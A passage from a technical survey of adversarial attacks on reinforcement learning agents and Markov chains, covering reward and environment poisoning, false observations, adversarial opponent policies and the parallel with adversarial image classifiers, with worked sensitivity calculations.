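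Rakhsha and colleagues bound the number of steps on which an agent that learns during the attack departs from the target policy. The bound is roughly the agent's regret in the attacked system divided by the margin m. If the regret after a million steps is 1,000 and the margin is 0.1, the agent departs from the target on at most about 10,000 steps, or 1%. A better learner is therefore easier to steer, because it sooner finds the policy that looks best. In simulations with a standard learning algorithm, attacks that did not change the target policy's rows succeeded, and their average cost per step fell towards zero. The total cost of unrestricted attacks grew in proportion to time.

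### Poisoning rewards instead

An attacker can also falsify the rewards instead of changing the transitions. False rewards cannot affect the satisfaction probability of a fixed policy, which depends only on transitions, so this attack works only on agents that learn or replan. To make the agent prefer setting B in the machine example, the attacker reports a reward of 0.845 instead of 1 whenever the machine runs on setting A.

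Rakhsha and colleagues show that an attack on rewards is always possible if nothing limits the size of the changes, and that finding the smallest such attack is a convex problem. The attack leaves the transitions unchanged, so the system visits each state as often as before under any policy, and the average reward is linear in the rewards.

In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, an extended version of the same work, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) let the attacker change both rewards and transition probabilities. Moving one unit of probability from a good next state to the worst one is an L1 change of 2, and it lowers the action's value by γ times the difference in value between the two states. Lowering the reward by one unit lowers the action's value by 1. If a unit of either change counts equally, the attacker can make a smaller change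 by altering transitions when γ times the difference exceeds 2. In the machine example, γ is 1 and the difference is 1.43, so falsifying rewards requires the smaller change, 0.155 compared with 0.22. If repairs took twice as long, the difference would be 2.2 and altering transitions would require the smaller change.

Reward poisoning can fail when the attacker cannot set each reward independently. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, study linear decision processes, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state and action. The attacker can change the weights but not the features, so lowering the reward for one action also changes the rewards for actions with similar features. If two actions have identical features, no choice of weights can make one look better than the other.

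Their test is a convex quadratic program. It finds the largest margin by which the attacker can make the target's actions look best in every state the target policy visits, without changing the rewards for those actions. If the margin is positive, the attacker can steer any learner whose average regret vanishes, using an average amount of tampering per episode that also vanishes. Otherwise, the total tampering needed for a successful attack grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard learner with no defences. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied the test to linear approximations of more complex environments. It distinguished easy-to-poison environments from hard ones, although the theory gives no guarantee for the original environments.

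## Attacks on observations, actions and opponents as changes in transitions

An attacker can harm a trained agent without changing the rules of its environment. A policy σ induces a Markov chain whose row for state s is the row that the table T gives for s and the action σ(s). If an attacker makes the agent take a different action in s, the chain's row for s changes even though T stays the same.

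### False observations

Suppose the system is in state s, but the attacker makes the agent see a nearby state s̃. The agent takes the action σ(s̃), and the system moves on from its true state. The row for s becomes

P′(s, s′) = T(s, σ(s̃), s′).

If B(s) is the set of false states that the attacker may show the agent in state s, the perturbation set at s contains one transition row for each action that the policy takes somewhere in B(s). The size of the change is the distance between the row of the action that the policy would take in s and the row of the action that it takes instead. The budget ε on the observation only determines which wrong actions the attacker can cause.

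Suppose the sender in the message protocol can *send* or *wait*, and the state includes the channel noise on a scale from 0 to 100. The policy is to send if the noise is below 50 and wait otherwise. The true noise is 49.9, and an attacker adds 0.2 to the reading.

| Reading | Action | to try | to lost | to delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9 | send | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 50.1 | wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |

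A change of 0.2 in the reading replaces the whole row, so the total variation distance between the old and new rows is 1, the largest possible. If the noise stays at 49.9 and the attacker repeats this at every attempt, the probability of delivery within four steps falls from 0.99 to 0. If the true noise is 30, the same attacker has no effect.

A neural network that chooses actions from camera images has boundaries like this one, and an adversarial example is an image that a slight change has moved across one of them.

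The attack also gives *try* → *try* a probability of 1, although that transition has probability 0 in the nominal induced chain, so a structure-preserving perturbation set for the chain would exclude this attack. But the attacker can use only transitions that some action already allows, so it cannot send the system to the dead end *broken* unless one of the sender's actions can lead there.

False observations do little harm when the actions have similar rows. The sender that chose between a radio and a cable, with delivery probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, has its chance of delivery reduced by at most 0.05 per attempt, however wrong its readings are.

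If the policy chooses its actions at random, let t be the total variation distance between its action probabilities in s and in s̃, and let D be the largest total variation distance between the rows of any two actions in s. The row for s then changes by at most t · D.

### State-adversarial decision processes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) modeled this attack as a state-adversarial Markov decision process in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They note that a fixed policy and a fixed attacker together act as a single policy, so ordinary methods can evaluate the pair. The value of a fixed policy under its worst attacker satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum in each state s over B(s), the set of observations the attacker can substitute for s.

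They also bound the loss in discounted reward by

2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · R · t,

where R is the largest reward in absolute value and t is now the largest distance between the action probabilities in any state and in any of its false states. For γ = 0.9 this is 182Rt, almost the same as the bound by Russo and Proutiere for replaced actions, and just as loose. For a policy that always takes its highest-valued action, t is either 0 or 1, so the bound says something useful only if no false observation changes any action.

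Choosing a good policy is harder here than in a robust decision process, because the perturbation set depends on the policy. An agent that takes the same action everywhere in B(s) leaves the attacker with only the nominal row for s, but that action may be a poor choice in some of those states. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state example where an attacker who confuses the states reduces the best ordinary policy's reward to zero, while a policy that picks actions at random is unaffected. They prove that deterministic policies are not always enough, and that sometimes no policy is best for every starting state. A robust decision process with independent rows has neither problem, since its agent sees the true state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) therefore warns against confusing the two models, both of which researchers call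 robust reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues attacked agents that play Atari games from the screen image. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, one step on the usual scale. The last column shows agents trained with a penalty for changing their action when the image changes slightly.

| Game | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, attacked | Agent trained with the penalty, attacked |
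|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 23.7 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,006 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the attack turned a perfect player into one that lost every point. Agents trained on attacked images without the penalty still scored −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway.

### Model checking an attacked policy

In a small enough environment, a model checker can calculate exactly how much harm false observations can do. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) analyse one particular attack by computing the trained network's action on the false observation in every reachable state and building the resulting Markov chain. To cover all attacks within the budget, they collect every action the network would take on any permitted false observation. These become the attacker's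 actions in a new decision process, and the model checker finds the attacker's best policy.

The tested agents observe a few whole numbers, one of which the attacker can alter. One agent drives a taxi with a ten-unit fuel tank. If the attacker can misreport the fuel level by up to two units, the probability that the taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger on board rises from 0 to 1. A simpler attack, which shifts the same number in the direction given by the network's gradient, raises it only to 0.25. Testing with the gradient attack alone also greatly understates the risk for an agent that trades on a simulated stock market. When this attack alters the selling price, the probability of bankruptcy is 0.08, but the worst case is 0.81.

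The exact calculation took 25 seconds for the fuel attack and 15 for the stock market, but it runs out of memory on large models sooner than the analysis of a single attack does.

Gross and colleagues also retrained the taxi agent for 5,000 episodes against an attack on one number in its observation. Before retraining, this attack made the taxi drive around forever with a passenger in 19% of runs. Retraining reduced this to 0%, but the probability of the same failure rose to 100% for attacks on each of the other numbers.

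### Which wrong actions do the most harm

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, drop the limit on pixel changes and use a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images, to alter what the image shows. One version of their attack, SHIFT-O, edits the current scene, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. The other, SHIFT-I, shows the agent a consistent but imaginary course of events, such as one in which a car has already passed the crossing.

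They tested several attacks on a Freeway agent with a defence that tries to reconstruct the true image. (An undefended agent scores about 34 without an attack.)

| Attack | Share of actions changed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| pixel noise of up to 15/255 | 3.2% | 29.0 |
| rotation by one degree | 26.9% | 27.2 |
| SHIFT-O | 22.8% | 21.8 |
| SHIFT-I | 51.4% | 10.6 |

Pixel noise fifteen times as strong as in the Atari experiments above changed few actions because the defence removed most of it. The rotation changed more actions than SHIFT-O but did less harm, because a wrong action does harm only in a state where it leads to a worse outcome. The number of replaced rows therefore does not determine the damage either.

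Attackers can exploit this by choosing when to act. In another test, Sun and colleagues limited SHIFT-O to the quarter of steps where the agent's estimated values for its best and worst actions differed most. This lowered an undefended Pong agent's score from 21 to −20.8.

False observations can also have a delayed effect. *WMAttack* (2026) considers agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. It notes that a corrupted observation can distort the agent's internal state and its predictions, so that errors build up. To describe such an agent as a Markov chain, the state must include the agent's memory. Because a false observation can alter that memory, it can change the agent's actions at later steps, even if the observations at those steps are correct.

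### The cost of allowing for false observations

An agent that knows its observations may be false can keep a list of all the states it could be in, given what it has seen and done, and choose the action with the highest worst-case value across that list. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested this rule on a 5 by 5 grid. The agent loses 1 point for every move. One cell ends the run with a gain of 10 points, and another ends it with a loss of 10. The attacker can report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one. They used 500 random seeds and recorded the worst result for each one across 21 trained attackers and the case of no attack.

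| Agent | No attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary, trusts its observations | 7 | −969 |
| cautious learning and cautious actions | −687 | −744 |
| cautious learning, trusts its observations when acting | −15 | −976 |

Runs stopped after 1,000 steps, so a score of −969 means that the attackers mostly kept the ordinary agent moving in circles. The cautious agent did better under attack but performed badly even without one. Some possible cell was usually close to the losing one, and in about 70% of runs without an attack the agent was still wandering when time ran out. The last row shows that its learned values were mostly sound, since an agent that used them directly had a median score of 7 without an attack. The rule for choosing actions accounted for most of the protection and most of the loss in performance without an attack. Cautious learning helped less, since an agent that acted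 cautiously but learned with the ordinary update rule scored −848 in the worst case, compared with −744 for the agent that also learned cautiously.

How much caution lowers the agent's score depends on how large the possible error is compared with the map. On a continuous version of the grid, the agent moved 0.5 per step and the attacker could shift its reported position by up to 0.25 in each direction. Without an attack, the cautious agent scored 3.7 and the ordinary one 4.1. Against attackers who searched for the most harmful report, the cautious agent scored 2.0 and the ordinary one −20.8.

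The strength of the test attackers also mattered on the 5 by 5 grid. The cautious agent averaged −159 against attackers trained specifically to beat it that could not see its list of possible cells, and −435 against those that could.

### Replaced actions

Another attacker lets the agent observe the true state but sometimes overrides its action. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, study an attacker who replaces the agent's action with another action b with probability α. The row becomes

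P′(s, s′) = (1 − α) · T(s, σ(s), s′) + α · T(s, b, s′).

The row moves by at most α in total variation, as with a component that an attacker controls part of the time, and by exactly α only if the two actions have no next state in common. A false observation is the case α = 1, with b limited to the actions the policy takes in nearby states.

Tessler and colleagues prove that this is a special case of a robust decision process with independent rows, and that some deterministic policy is optimal. The attacker changes the expected rewards in the same proportion. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) notes that this is closely related to sets based on total variation. The two differ, though, because the attacker can only mix in rows that belong to existing actions.

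In the message protocol, suppose an attacker replaces *send* with *wait* with probability 0.1. The row for *try* becomes 0.1 for *try*, 0.09 for *lost* and 0.81 for *delivered*. The message arrives within four steps with probability 0.972, compared with 0.99 without the attack. An attacker who can move any 0.1 of probability, including to *broken*, lowers it to 0.88. A designer who modelled the action attacker with the full total-variation ball would overestimate the drop in this probability about sixfold.

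Tessler and colleagues also analyse continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies. The attacker nudges every action, so the system carries out (1 − α) · a + α · b. They compare nudging to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than expected, and random replacement to a sudden push. Under nudging, α no longer limits how far the row moves. If the action fully determines the next state, even a tiny nudge can move all the probability to a different state. As with false observations, the agent may need to randomise.

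### Opponents

When several agents share an environment, the transition probabilities that one of them faces depend on what the others do. Let T(s, a, b, s′) be the probability of moving to s′ when the victim takes action a and its opponent takes action b. If the opponent chooses b with probability ρ(b | s), the victim faces the table

T_ρ(s, a, s′) = Σ ρ(b | s) · T(s, a, b, s′), summed over all b.

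An attacker who controls the opponent can choose any ρ. The rules of the game limit the resulting rows, but these rows can be far from the nominal ones. For example, suppose a second warehouse robot normally blocks an aisle 10% of the time. An attacker who parks it there raises this to 100%, a change of 0.9. A max-distance budget large enough to cover this attack would also let the attacker send the first robot down the stairwell with probability 0.9, which a parked robot cannot do. Directly modelling the opponent's possible actions avoids this problem.

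If the victim's policy is fixed, the victim is part of the attacker's environment, and the attacker faces an ordinary decision process. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to solve it for simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner has to cross a line and a blocker has to stop the runner. The attacker trained a blocker for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the steps used to train the victims. This blocker never stood up but won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

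To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner.

| Runner | Loses to the normal blocker | Loses to the adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| does not see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

The adversarial blocker takes up positions that make the runner's network choose bad actions, and it hardly obstructs the runner physically. Every observation the runner receives is true. Unfamiliar behaviour alone is not enough to win, since a blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. Further training against the adversarial blocker protected the runner from it, but repeating the attack produced a new blocker that won by physically obstructing the runner.

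Much stronger agents have the same weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that beats the Go program KataGo even when KataGo uses ten million steps of search per move. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help. KataGo's developers then added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker still won 56% of games against the updated program at 65,536 search steps per move.

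Attackers may also control a teammate or a bystander. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attacks through a neutral agent, which do not require access to a member of the victim's team. It also questions earlier results on corrupted teammates, because one teammate acting at random can already make the team fail much more often. Some of the harm in those experiments may come from losing a teammate's help rather than from manipulation of the others.

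### Real and inferred transitions

The attacks above all take place while the agent is acting, and they change the chain that its policy induces. An attacker can instead falsify only what the agent learns about the transitions.

| Attack | Transition table the agent faces when deployed | Chain induced by its policy |
|---|---|---|
| false observations after training | unchanged | changes directly |
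| replaced actions | unchanged, but the agent's choice does not always take effect | changes directly |
| new strategy for an opponent | changes | changes directly |
| false transitions during training only | unchanged | changes only if the agent learns a different policy |

The attack in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* is of the last kind, like environment poisoning. The true table X is drawn at random from a known list and stays the same during training and use. Before training, the attacker draws a false table Y with a probability that depends on X, and the agent learns from Y. This randomness prevents an agent that knows the attacker's rule from working backwards to X, which it could do if each true table always produced the same false table and no two true tables shared one.

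The paper illustrates the attack with a country that sends drones to probe an enemy's air defences. The enemy tosses a coin to decide whether the drones meet any defence, borrowing equipment if necessary. The country then learns nothing about the true defences from the drones, even if it knows about the coin.

Suppose each possible table has its own best policy, and any other policy loses at least g. If the best possible guess of X from Y is wrong with probability e, the agent's expected loss is at least g · e. If two tables are equally likely and Y carries no information about X, e is ½ and the expected loss is at least g/2. In an example with three states and two possible tables, the agent's best response is optimal for neither table, and its expected loss is 3.84, about 44% of its value without an attack.

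An attacker can pick a random permutation of the states and use it to relabel every observation throughout training, without knowing the true transition table. The agent then learns a consistent but false table. False observations of this kind would change the induced chain directly if the attacker used them after training.

The attack is "invincible" only if the agent stops learning when training ends. In the three-state example, the two tables give different next states for every action, so the agent could identify the true table from a single genuine transition.

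### Choosing the strength of an attack in training

Designers also attack their own agents during training to make them more robust, and must decide how strong the attacks should be. An error in position that is harmless in an open hall can be fatal on a narrow bridge. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, an agent under constant strong attack never learns to cross it.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* therefore limits the damage an attack may do, rather than its size. Let Q be the best expected reward after taking an action in a state without an attack, and Q_worst the best expected reward under the strongest attack. An attack preserves a fraction f of the reward if an agent that adapts to it can still get at least

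Q_worst + f · (Q − Q_worst).

For the radio from the previous section, Q is 0.95 and Q_worst is 0.85. With f = 0.6, the attack must leave a value of at least 0.91, so the jammer may lower Q by only 0.04 instead of the full 0.1. The radio then still looks better than the cable, whose value is 0.90. With f = 0.3, which gives the worst case more weight, the limit is 0.88 and the cable looks better.

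For large problems, a neural network estimates the expected reward for each state and attack strength. The attacker tries 40 strengths, each three quarters of the one before, and finds the largest that keeps the estimate above the limit. It then draws the actual strength at random, mostly from below this value, so that the network also gets data for other strengths.

The definition covers attacks on transitions as well as observations, but the deep-learning experiments use only false observations, on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. Agents trained against attacks of one constant strength coped well with that strength but much less well with weaker or stronger attacks. Agents trained with strengths drawn uniformly at random were more broadly protected. Agents trained with f = 0.6 earned more than these at every strength tested, and without an attack, though each result rests on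 only three training runs.

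## What these attacks share with adversarial images

Many of the false observations in the previous section were adversarial examples. Oakley and colleagues treat a transition matrix much as research on adversarial examples treats an image. The comparison is most useful if small changes do great harm for the same reason in both cases, which we can check with a calculation.

### How an attack on an image works

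A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour of each pixel. It computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest. CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image consists of 3,072 numbers.

The attacker takes an image x that the classifier labels correctly and adds a perturbation r. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) defines r as adversarial if the classifier assigns x + r to a different class and no entry of r exceeds a limit ε in absolute value. The permitted images form a ball around x in max distance. For CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range.

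The attacker searches this ball for the image with the highest training loss L, which grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct label. A standard method is projected gradient descent. It starts from a random point in the ball and computes how a small change in each number would affect L. It then moves every number by a fixed step in the direction that raises L, sets any number that has left the ball back to its edge, and repeats.

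Designers use the same attack in adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as

min over θ of the average over images of [ max over r in the ball of L(θ, x + r, y) ],

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters and y for the correct label. The attacker controls the inner maximum and the designer the outer minimum. Choosing a policy for the worst case in a robust decision process is a problem of the same form.

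### From spam filters to images

Attacks on classifiers are older than adversarial images. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) traces them to work from 2004 onwards showing that a few careful changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues extended such attacks to nonlinear classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013). Their attacker minimises the score a classifier uses to judge whether a file is malicious, while keeping the file within a maximum distance of the original. They advise the attacker to push the score as low as this limit allows, because a designer can stop an attack that barely succeeds by adjusting the threshold slightly. They also warn that gradient descent can end in a flat region, which can happen with Markov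 chains too. One of their tests used detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove any. A list of vulnerable transitions similarly limits which changes an attacker can make.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest perturbation that makes a network choose a given wrong class, whereas Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the perturbation and minimised the classifier's score. Both formulations can also be applied to a Markov chain.

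Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every image they tried, in every network they studied. Many of these examples also fooled networks trained with other settings or on other data. Random noise did much less harm. For one network that classifies handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel caused an error on every image, while random noise five times as large caused errors on only 5% of images.

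### How robust classifiers are now

Ordinary image classifiers still have almost no resistance to adversarial images. Krone and colleagues attacked one that labels 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, they fooled it on all 9,498 images it had labeled correctly. Their attack uses only the classifier's output probabilities, and it typically needed about 50 tries per image. Against an adversarially trained network from Bartoldson and colleagues, the same attack succeeded on 18 of 100 images.

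*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended classifiers from the public leaderboard RobustBench with the best ordinary ones. The table gives the share of test images each classifier labels correctly. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and ImageNet has 1,000.

| Test set and budget | Best ordinary classifier, no attack | Most robust classifier, no attack | Most robust classifier, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
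| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The leaderboard's newest entry is from 2024, so progress on this benchmark seems to have slowed. The defended classifiers also do worse than ordinary ones when there is no attack.

Larger networks and more training data improve accuracy under attack only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and predict that this accuracy will level off near 90% on CIFAR-10. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors. In a small test, people also reached only about 90% on the attacked images. Roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original label, so 100% is not a sensible target for this benchmark.

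A classifier that resists small changes to images may still classify them differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On images designed to make a given classifier disagree with another, its label matched individual participants' choices about half the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

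### The correspondence

Oakley and colleagues divide work on image classifiers and on Markov chains into the same three stages. First, a designer trains the classifier on labelled images, or obtains the chain's transition matrix by specifying it or learning it from observations. Second, the designer measures the classifier's performance on new images, or calculates the chain's satisfaction probability. Third, the classifier or the system that the chain models goes into use, and the designer assumes that it will perform as well as before. The attacker acts in this third stage and makes that assumption false.

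| Image classifier | Markov chain |
|---|---|
| image | transition matrix |
| ball of radius ε around the image | ball of radius ε around the matrix |
| confidence in the correct label | satisfaction probability |
| the classifier picks a wrong label | the satisfaction probability falls below the designer's threshold |
| altered image given to a classifier in use | altered transitions in a system in use |

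In both kinds of attack, a small limit on the size of the perturbation can represent the attacker's wish to stay unnoticed. The comparison does not cover environment poisoning, which happens during training.

Oakley and colleagues say the comparison was vital to how they posed and solved the problem, but is "not a formal analysis". They call the analogy imperfect because the second stage has a different purpose in each case. Testing a classifier measures how good the model is, while calculating a satisfaction probability measures how good the system itself is.

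The table matches the parts of two optimisation problems, but almost any attack with a budget would fit it. A more specific similarity would be that many changes, each too small to matter alone, add up to a large effect.

### How small changes add up in a classifier

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain adversarial images this way. Their argument starts with a linear classifier for two classes, which computes the score

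w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and chooses a class according to its sign. An attacker who wants to lower the score reduces every input with a positive weight by ε and raises every input with a negative weight by ε. The score falls by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

With 3,072 inputs, weights of average size 0.1 and a budget of 8/255, the score falls by 9.6, although each change moves it by only about 0.003 on average. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If all the weights are equally large, random changes typically move the score by only 0.17, which is √3072, or about 55, times smaller. This fits the weak effect of random noise that Szegedy and colleagues observed.

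Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits attacked with a budget of 0.25, though people can still read the attacked digits.

For a deep network, the fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the training loss with respect to the image in place of a linear model's weights. In one step, it changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the handwritten digits in a test set. After adversarial training, a network of the same kind misclassified 17.9% under the same attack.

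There is evidence that deep networks are not close to linear near an image, although the success of this method suggests that they are. A common type of network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds that the lines from images to their attacked versions cross many of these regions, more than lines in random directions do. For deep networks, the sum of absolute weights is therefore only a rough guide to the effect of an attack.

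### The same calculation for a Markov chain

One can derive a similar sum for the requirement that a run eventually reaches a goal. Let x(t) be the nominal probability of reaching the goal from state t. Let N(s) be the expected number of visits to s before the run reaches either the goal or a state from which the goal cannot be reached.

The section on computing the worst attack used the rule that a small shift of probability in a row counts once for every expected visit. If the probability of moving from s to t rises by a small amount h, the satisfaction probability therefore changes by about

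h · N(s) · x(t).

The sensitivity to a transition is thus the expected number of visits to its source, multiplied by the probability of success from its target.

To see this from the equations for reachability, let P′ be the attacked matrix, X = P′ − P the matrix of changes, and x′(u) the new probability of success from state u. Subtracting the old equation for u from the new one gives

x′(u) − x(u) = Σ P′(u, v) · (x′(v) − x(v)) + Σ X(u, v) · x(v).

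This has the same form as an equation for expected total cost, in which every visit to u adds the second sum. From the initial state, the total change is therefore

Σ N′(s) · X(s, t) · x(t), summed over all s and t,

where N′(s) is the expected number of visits in the attacked chain. This is exact unless the attack creates a new trap that the system cannot leave. For a small attack, N′ is close to N, which gives the approximation above. Chen and colleagues state the same result with matrices.

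Solving one linear system gives x for all states and solving another gives N, and together they give the sensitivity to every transition. Similarly, a single backward pass through an image network gives the sensitivity to every pixel.

Unlike pixels, the entries in a row must still sum to 1. By the sorting method described earlier, an attacker with a small max-distance budget ε lowers the better half of the next states it can change by ε each and raises the worse half by ε each. If their number is odd, the middle one stays the same. The first-order loss, which ignores changes in the number of visits, is

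ε · Σ N(s) · (sum of x over the better half − sum of x over the worse half),

where the outer sum covers all vulnerable states. (Chen and colleagues print the two halves in the opposite order, which would make the loss negative.) The formula assumes that every listed probability can move by ε in either direction. Transitions with probability 0 can only rise, so they can be in the worse half but not in the better one.

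The similarity to the linear classifier is clearer if m(s) is the median of x over the next states that the attacker can change from s. The loss then becomes

ε · Σ N(s) · |x(t) − m(s)|, summed over all vulnerable transitions.

This is again ε times a sum of absolute weights. The weight of a transition is the number of visits to its source times the difference between the value of its target and the median for its row.

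The small chain with a hazard from the section on threat models gives a quick check. When the attacker controls state 1 and may add transitions, and there is no deadline, the expected number of visits to state 1 is 0.714. With a budget of 0.1, the first-order loss is

0.1 · 0.714 · (1 + 0.952 − 0.571 − 0) = 0.099.

The estimated satisfaction probability is 0.473, and the true value is 0.477.

Many small changes add up in this way only if the budget limits each of them separately. An L1 budget limits their total size, so within a row only the best and the worst next state count, as in the earlier estimate for L1 budgets. Similarly, an attacker with a total L1 budget against a linear classifier would use it on the inputs with the largest weights.

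### Many rows and repeated visits

A loss can build up across many states or through repeated visits to one state. In the example of ten relays from the section on distances, it builds up across states, since a message passes through each relay at most once. Lowering every forwarding probability by 0.01 reduces the probability of delivery by 0.087. If each forwarding probability instead rose or fell by 0.01 at random, the probability of delivery would typically change by only about 0.03, because the increases and decreases would partly cancel. Deliberate changes to pixels likewise have more effect than random changes of the same size because they do not cancel.

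Repeated visits can do much more harm. Suppose a system stays in its initial state with probability 0.98, reaches the goal with probability 0.019 and enters a hazard with probability 0.001. It eventually succeeds with probability 0.019/0.02 = 0.95. On average it spends 1/0.02 = 50 steps in the initial state, so a shift of 0.01 from the goal to the hazard should lower the probability of success by

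50 · 0.01 · (1 − 0) = 0.5.

The true probability after the attack is 0.009/0.02 = 0.45, so the estimate is exact. The attack does not change the probability of staying, so the number of visits remains 50.

The estimate is less accurate when an attack makes the system stay longer. If the attacker moves 0.01 of probability from reaching the goal to staying, the first-order loss is 50 · 0.01 · (1 − 0.95) = 0.025. But the attack also doubles the expected number of visits to 100, so the true loss is 0.05.

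Random errors do not cancel in this system, because the same wrong probability applies at every visit. If a modeller measured 0.019 for the goal and 0.001 for the hazard, but the true values were 0.009 and 0.011, the system would be just as unreliable as under the attack. For images, by contrast, random noise is far less harmful than an attack of the same size.

The number of inputs matters less for a chain than for a classifier. If an attack moves at most t of the probability in each row, the loss is at most t times the expected number of visits to vulnerable states in the attacked chain. If a warehouse robot crosses only ten of a million cells on the way to its goal, only visits to those ten count toward this bound. A system with a single vulnerable state can be far more fragile if it spends a long time there.

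A deadline limits this effect because it limits the number of visits. If the system with the 0.98 probability of staying has only ten steps, it spends an average of about 9.1 of them in its initial state. The same shift of 0.01 then lowers the probability of success by 0.091, from 0.174 to 0.082.

### Which states matter most in the 3 by 3 grid

When Oakley and colleagues let an attacker control one cell at a time, the robot had six steps to reach the goal. With a deadline, the value of a next state depends on the time left, so each visit needs its own term. For a deadline of K steps, the first-order change for a vulnerable state s is

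Σ Pr(in s after k steps) · X(s, t) · x(t, K − 1 − k),

summed over all next states t and over k from 0 to K − 1. Here x(t, j) is again the probability of reaching the goal from t within j steps while avoiding the hazards. A cell therefore matters more if the robot visits it often and if the attacker can move probability between next states of very different value.

At a budget of 0.1, the ranking of four cells depends on whether the attacker may add transitions:

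| Rank | Structure-preserving attacker | Attacker who may add transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell above the start (0.094) | centre (0.24) |
| 2 | centre (0.056) | start (0.17) |
| 3 | start (0.0066) | cell above the start (0.15) |
| 4 | cell below the goal (0) | cell below the goal (0.01) |

Every run visits the start, but a structure-preserving attacker can do little there because the two possible next cells have almost the same value. Moving 0.1 of probability there causes a loss of 0.0066, so the two values differ by no more than about 0.07. From the cell above the start, the robot can enter a hazard, whose value is 0, so the values of the possible next states differ much more. An attack on this cell causes a loss 14 times as large, even though some runs may never visit it.

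When the attacker can add transitions, it can make a hazard a possible next state from every controlled cell. The start then becomes important because every run passes through it. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can take 0.1 of probability from each of the start's two transitions and add 0.1 to each hazard, moving 0.2 in total. With a budget of 0.2, it can move only 0.3, because one of those transitions has a probability of 0.1. The loss should therefore grow by about half, and it rises from 0.17 to 0.26.

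The centre ranks above the start even though the robot doesn't have to pass through it. A loss of 0.24 there means the attacker moves more than 0.2 of probability per visit or the robot visits more than once on average. The first is more likely, because a central cell has more neighbours and so probably more transitions for the attacker to lower.

The robot always moves from the cell below the goal to the goal, so an added transition to a hazard replaces a certain success with a certain failure. The loss is therefore the budget times the number of visits. The losses are 0.01 and 0.02 at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, so the robot visits this cell in only about one run in ten. Changing the transitions out of the goal or a hazard does not help the attacker, because by then the run has already met or violated the requirement.

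The changes to individual probabilities also follow the formula. When Oakley and colleagues let the attacker control three cells at once, including the one to the left of the goal, the worst attack made moving from that cell into the goal less likely and moving back towards the start more likely. It never raised the probability of entering the cell below the goal, which is almost as good for the robot as the goal.

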